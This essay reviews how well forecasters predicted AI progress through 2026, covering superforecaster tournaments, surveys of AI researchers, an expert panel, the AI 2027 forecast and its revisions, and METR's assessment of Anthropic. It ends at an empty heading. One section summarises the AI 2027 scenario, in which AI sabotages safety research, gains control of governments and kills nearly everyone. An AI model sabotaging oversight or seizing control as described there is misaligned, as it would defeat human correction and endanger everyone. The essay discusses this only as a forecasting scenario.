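The Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, was the biggest surprise. The superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible, and a logarithmic score of −ln 0.023 = 3.77. The experts' 8.6% gives 0.84 and 2.45. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. The two groups did almost equally badly on the Brier score, but the logarithmic score separates them more clearly because the experts had thought the outcome nearly four times as likely.

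Rapid progress in large language models drove all four outcomes, and forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The outcomes are therefore better counted as one large surprise than as four, and a good forecaster could miss one through bad luck. If the outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

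Tournament participants could have known, though, that recent forecasts on two of their own questions had been much too low. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes how earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU were commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind and compared with the results in mid-2022. The true scores were far into the upper tail of those forecasts. Participants could still change their own numbers until the end of October.

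Other results of the tournament make it harder to draw a simple lesson. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, though still not enough to beat the trend. (The rules had an advantage, since many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen.)

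Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to specialists' optimism about their own subject.

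The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction, were all close to zero. This result doesn't justify citing the surprises of 2025 as proof that high estimates of AI catastrophe are sound, or relying on the superforecasters' reputation to dismiss them. With so few questions, however, a modest link could have gone undetected.

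### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace ran a much larger survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when machines would reach various milestones. She explains its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecasts from the first two rounds with what actually happened.

The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast well. By Alexander's grading, AI reached six milestones earlier than their median dates and six later. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

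The researchers surveyed in 2022 answered the same questions and did far worse. AI reached nine milestones earlier than their median dates and none later, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Their forecast for a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, although one had already beaten a former champion in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

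Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, and give about the same number whenever someone asks. If so, their predicted dates should move later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the six-year shift expected if respondents had kept giving the same number. The 2016 group's success may therefore have been partly luck.

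The answers about famous mathematics problems fit this suspicion. Grace asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 estimate was 27 years, or 2050. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI became much better at mathematics between the two surveys, yet the expected date moved about four years later. Different people answered each time, so the shift may be noise, but a group that was learning from events should have moved the date earlier.

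The researchers made large revisions to their forecasts on other questions. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, but in 2022 they moved that date to 2037.

### A survey with a one-year deadline

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most respondents who worked on AI were early in their careers. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The survey therefore tests the forecasts of people who expect fast progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, compared the forecasts with what happened.

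| Question | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
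| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from the one for Cybench. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid advertising high scores on a test of hacking. Many respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue.

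The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect only because two errors offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who had already answered guessed about 30 points too low, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that AI had passed their median before 2025 began. People who answered afterwards read too much into the jump and guessed about 10 points too high.

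The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, which accounts for the rest of the gap. Measured as ratios, the outdated figure and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error.

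By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected more than three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did, and some of the highest forecasts assumed job losses that had not yet happened. People who spend their days thinking about AI probably overestimate how much other people think about it.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected such machines later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was also little help in judging whose long-term views to trust.

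### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public in regular rounds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. In most of its forecasts, the panel expected much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

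AI soon exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of his colleagues, had forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Late in 2025 the median expert forecast a top score of 14% on the hardest ones in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute wrote that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

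In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best-known measurements come from the evaluation organisation METR. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

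The experts' forecasts also fitted together badly. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert expected it to do so in 2030. The doubling time would have to lengthen to between two and a half and three years, starting almost immediately. The superforecasters, who said 2028, assumed a much milder slowdown. The IEA repeatedly made the same kind of assumption about solar power. (The medians for the two questions may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert believed both.)

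In the same survey, panel members again estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, nine months after their first answers. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the participants, 15% moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

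Superforecasters were further off than experts about AI in 2022, so it is encouraging that they have since moved their forecasts about twice as far and halved the gap. Nobody yet knows whether either group moved far enough. A small revision is defensible, because a better score on a programming test is only weak evidence about society in 2040. The panel's short-range forecasts are harder to excuse. In September 2025 the institute announced that forecasters had underestimated AI on benchmarks, and two months later the panel did so again.

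Still, early misses like these exaggerate the bias. A benchmark forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show before 2030 that it was too high. Any list of early failures will therefore contain mostly underestimates, even if the panel errs equally often in both directions. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. Four of its five benchmark medians were too low, two of them only slightly.

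### A misreported question

The panel's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the institute had actually asked what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" described events better than "slow" or "moderate" progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticised the question and how the institute had reported it, and a blogger who writes as titotal raised the matter with the institute.

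An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 25% if she expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, even though her own probability of rapid progress is zero. Another expert could also answer 25% if she sees a 25% chance of progress so fast that every panel member would call it rapid, and expects no one to call it rapid otherwise.

The institute asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" because it can score the answers by counting votes, even though people may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid. After the criticism, it changed the report and its public announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, thought the error had no large effect on the main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

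This was a good correction, because the institute changed the wording wherever the error appeared and the critics could check the result. But it could not fix the figure itself. At least one respondent admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did the same, so the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

### What AI had proved by late 2026

In August and September 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened about a year later.

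In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that they would have recommended the paper presenting the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation", and bet that progress was not about to plateau.

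The bet soon proved right. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists older problems that AI had settled by August, including the Lindenstrauss retraction problem of 1964 and a case of the Forsythe conjecture of 1968. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians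 confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had therefore expected such a problem to be solved about 28 years later than it was. Even the 2022 revision, which moved the forecast date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, was 11 years too late.

The panel's 60% is harder to call a miss, because its Brier score is a respectable 0.16 and "by 2040" includes 2026. But if the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the period, they would have given the first year only about a 4% chance. In a later round, after Navier–Stokes had been solved, the panel's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Professional mathematicians were surprised too. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis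 might come in 2050.

Forecasters who had named late dates could still argue about the wording, because Alpöge worked with Claude and did not just wait for its answer. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. Metaculus should keep to its rules, but a forecaster who used them to defend a late date for AI mathematics in general would be evading the evidence.

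### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd found two causes of error in his own forecasts that probably apply to the panels as well. One was uncertainty about which trend to extend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Suppose an ability used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. In two years it will grow 11-fold if the old trend returns and 64-fold if the new one continues. A forecaster who can't tell which will happen may settle on about 26-fold. That figure will be 59% too low if the new trend continues and more than double the actual growth if the old one returns. It is a sensible compromise, but neither trend would produce it. She would do better to publish both figures with their probabilities. After one year, growth would be 3.3-fold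 on the old trend and 8-fold on the new one, which is usually enough of a difference to tell them apart.

The other cause was that forecasters treated a steep curve as a straight line. Scores on a hard benchmark usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Suppose the ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubles at regular intervals. A score of 2% will then rise to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. A forecaster who extends the first two steps in a straight line will expect about 21% after seven steps instead of 72%. The mistake is largest when scores are still low, as they were on LiveCodeBench Pro.

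This explains little of the FrontierMath miss. In Epoch AI's own measurements, the best score rose from about 19% for o3 to 41% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two figures gives 57% for September 2026, and the curve gives 61%. The actual score was 94%. Progress in mathematics sped up in 2026, so even a forecaster using the curve would have predicted far too low a score.

Many forecasters also started from outdated scores. Some AI Digest respondents reasoned from a SWE-bench score of 55% after o3 had already reached 72%, and the researchers of 2022 predicted things that machines had already done. If an ability doubles every four months, a three-month-old figure is 41% too low. Even the newest public score may be out of date. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that AI companies have stronger internal models.

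One remedy is to extend the latest trend and depart from it only for a stated reason. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, drew a straight line through language models' scores at forecasting world events and projected that the models would match superforecasters in about a year. By July 2026 the institute judged that they probably had, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Trends can also mislead. Many AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench scores to keep climbing to about 90%, but the scores stopped at 81%.

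### Whether benchmarks overstate practical effects

A panel member whose forecasts were too low on every benchmark might reply that benchmark scores matter little. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. On this view, panels that underestimated benchmark scores may still be right about what happens outside the tests.

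Some of the scores deserve less weight than they received. A reader of the institute's post on LiveCodeBench Pro pointed out that the 33% came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Record scores also favour lucky models, because each record is the best result among many models.

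Changes to the tests can distort trends too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined seven systems that METR had measured with both an old and a new version of its time-horizon test. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically 2.3 times as long on the new one. Horizons that doubled every seven months on the old test would therefore double about every six months on the new one, although the systems had not changed. Seven systems are too few for a precise figure. Costa also found that 73% of the measurements in the paper's sample came from METR, so an error in METR's method could affect most of the evidence.

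In mathematics, AI's progress on benchmarks has been followed by new discoveries. Sceptics could reasonably doubt in 2025 that this would happen, and Todd was among those who expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and discovering something new. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports on 49 open research problems that Epoch AI had collected alongside FrontierMath. By autumn 2026 AI had solved five alone and mathematicians working with AI had solved five more, including one of the three classed as potential breakthroughs. That is only 20%, far below AI's score on FrontierMath, but human mathematicians had not managed to solve these problems.

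The economic evidence is mixed. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most panel members expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. In both cases the practical effect was larger than forecast, contrary to the reply's prediction.

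But revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because customers may pay for a tool before they know whether it makes them more productive. A hundred billion dollars is also less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. Todd finds no large effect on economic growth or employment so far, as most forecasters had expected. Anyone who thought in 2025 that high benchmark scores would quickly transform the economy was too optimistic, even if they predicted the scores correctly.

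## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI could overtake people at every kind of mental work before the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Nine months after publication, newspapers reported that he had moved his forecast to a later date. Ten months after that, he and his colleagues forecast that the decisive step would probably come in 2027 after all. They dated nearly every revision and explained most of them, so outsiders can check each one.

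### The scenario and its title

The AI 2027 scenario begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a meal or fix code but often make mistakes. By early 2026, AI has made progress in AI software 50% faster. A year later, the leading company, called OpenBrain, has nearly automated programming, and China steals its model. AI systems then build better successors at an increasing pace. Within about a year they reach superintelligence, meaning they far surpass the best people at everything.

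Meanwhile, staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee votes to continue, AI gains control of governments and factories, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design and narrowly succeed.

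Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the story their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the choice of 2027 in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview recorded early that year. When they began drafting in 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. His median had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025, but they kept the story's dates because changing them would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's own median was 2031.

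The authors still regarded 2027 as roughly the likeliest single year, but both men thought that it would probably end without AGI.

### Two records of changing dates

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of both men's median forecasts for AGI. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

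| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Reason or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Inferred from his 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No reason listed |
| August 2021 | 2029 | No reason listed |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI, but no evidence is listed |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and a colleague had argued that AI would still have gaps to close after mastering the benchmarks |
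| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | No separate reason listed |

The fastest change was a shift of twenty years within 2020, and no explanation for it is recorded. OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-3 that summer may have contributed. Part of the change may also come from the wording, because the November 2020 statement was about a "point of no return", not AGI.

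| When | Lifland's median for AGI | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He thought that people working on AI were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly, but probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets, but partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
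| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI did better on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave even earlier dates |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |

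Lifland's July 2022 revision was justified because he named results that had surprised him and moved his date in the direction they implied. His mid-2024 revision looks more like drift toward his colleagues' opinions. Such opinions can be evidence, but in 2021 he had discounted the views of similar people because the field attracts those who expect AGI soon.

Lifland's first five revisions all moved his median earlier, by a total of 29 years in about four years. By 2024 he could have guessed the direction of his next revision. The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts had the same fault of being revised repeatedly in one direction.

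### The first model and its critics

Along with the scenario, the group published a computer model for estimating the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any programming task the best engineers do, but faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, a 45% chance that each doubling would take less time than the last, and a 10% chance that growth would slow.

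The second possibility, which the group calls superexponential growth, makes the forecast date much earlier. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks, the next doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, after 34 months, compared with 55 if every doubling took five months. After 50 months, there would be no limit to the length of the tasks it could do.

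If the AI instead starts with tasks that take just under a minute, it will reach the working-year mark only 7 months later than the first AI did, although at a constant pace the difference would be 30 months. The date therefore depends little on the starting ability, which METR can measure, and heavily on the 10% reduction, which is largely a guess. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 100 months instead of 50.

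The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model's roughly 300 lines of code and raised many objections in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic reply, identifies the model's growth curve as the main target of those objections. Critics also complained that the model gave no range of uncertainty for some of the numbers that affected its results most.

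Lifland checked titotal's critique for errors before it was published. On 8 June 2025, eleven days before the critique, he had released a corrected model, which titotal said addressed some of the objections but not most of them. In the podcast interview, Lifland also credited Peter Johnson, who had found problems before titotal did. The corrections were one of two reasons Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033.

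The main disagreement, over what such a model is good for, remained unresolved. titotal objected most strongly to people making life decisions based on a toy model that had no solid theory or track record. Lifland answered that people need some estimate, that this model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others find its faults. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

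Lifland's answer justifies publishing the model, and the corrections show that publication worked as he hoped. His answer is a weaker reason to trust the model's output. When a simulation turns a guess about the growth curve into a date, the guess looks like a measurement, and most readers never read the code.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the forecast but also criticised it. Its forecasters had studied the model in Berkeley with Kokotajlo and Lifland, and they contributed their own version to the April 2025 publication. Their median for the superhuman coder was 2032, later than anyone else's. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes the later date to expected bottlenecks in research, commercial pressure on the AI companies to do other things, and interference from governments. None of these depends on the shape of a curve, so even a perfect correction of the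 code would not have addressed these concerns.

### The model of December 2025

At the end of 2025 the group replaced the model. The new one first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will match human researchers' "taste" (their judgment about which experiments are worth running), and then how fast AI will improve once it does the research itself.

The new model's most important change is that it links the time horizon to effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by a factor for more efficient methods. Companies are increasing their spending on chips and researchers at a rate they can't keep up for long. If AI has not automated research by about 2030, effective compute will grow more slowly and each further doubling of the horizon will take longer. The forecast therefore has a longer tail of late dates than one that extends the trend over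 calendar time.

Lifland raised the probability of superexponential growth to 90%, with a wide range for how strong it is. His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. He also thinks that an AI able to do a hundred-year task would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one minute to five takes many. Both arguments make it plausible that growth eventually speeds up, but they don't establish when. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two big limitations.

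The new model also has a new first milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, yet Lifland's median for it in January 2026 was early 2032, two years later than his April 2025 median for the superhuman coder.

### The headlines of January 2026

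The *Guardian* reported the later dates under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post* ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project replied that the articles contained substantial errors. Some implied that Kokotajlo had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output. They also presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the website's default settings were Lifland's.

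| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About two and a half years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About three and a half years later |
| Likeliest year for both | About 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | One or two years later |

The authors were right to object to comparisons that treated 2027 and Lifland's new median as if both were Kokotajlo's forecasts. These comparisons made it look as though Kokotajlo had pushed back his AGI forecast by eight years. He had already said publicly in February 2025, before the scenario came out, that his median was 2028.

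The word "delays" was still accurate, because both medians had moved later by more than the nine months that had passed. The authors had also made the mistake easy to make. They put a year in the title and called the story their best guess. They waited until 22 November 2025 to add a front-page note saying that 2027 was the likeliest year and that their medians were longer. In January they conceded that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode prominently, and they changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's. Lifland said in the interview that the name had contributed to people's focus on the date more than the group had anticipated.

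### The authors grade themselves

A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared their scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. For each quantitative prediction, it calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
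| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | A rise from 72% to 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace, perhaps except for the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Already noticeable | Behind, mainly because the authors had overestimated it at the start |

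Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that METR's time horizon measurements were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrectly drawn curve the group had circulated.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by subject gave between 58% and 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, the authors based their headline figure of 65% on the method that gave lower results, but it is only a rough guide because the results span 26 points.

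In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors added some delay for an expected slowdown in computing power and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. As more data came in, they revised their pace estimate from 65% to about 75% in July, then to between 70% and 90% in August.

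Many of the scenario's qualitative predictions also held up. FutureSearch cites its prediction that training AI to write code would also make it good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch admits that a list of similarities can't measure a scenario's accuracy, and notes that China had played a much smaller part than in the scenario. It still moved its own forecast date from 2032 to 2031.

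### Earlier dates in spring and summer

The medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier twice in 2026. The table combines figures from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

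The main reason for the April change was faster growth in METR's time horizons. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that, in METR's revised data, they had recently doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The revised data was strong evidence of faster growth, but part of the increase came from METR's new version of the test, which Costa found makes growth look faster even for the same AI systems.

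Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what the Automated Coder requires. He had assumed it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced that to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brought his date forward by about six months, a third of the total shift. His judgment may be good, but outsiders can't check it as they can the doubling time.

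In August the group tried two more ways of predicting the Automated Coder, one from AI companies' revenue and another from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

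The answer depends heavily on the first number, and the evidence for that number conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. The method gives a date of spring 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it starts from 4.

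All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters' stated ranges are more informative. Kokotajlo was 80% sure that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

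### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

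The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

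Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

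Readers cannot weigh all the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% estimate is the hardest to check because the reasons for it were redacted.

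For AI progress to double in pace, the research work behind it would have to speed up by much more than double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, the work has to speed up by the square of three, or ninefold.

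Cotra's own range was four to nine, and she raised her estimate to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. The two figures support each other only weakly, because Cotra's depends on the assumed equal weights and the staff's depends on self-assessments, which tend to be too high.

### Back to 2027

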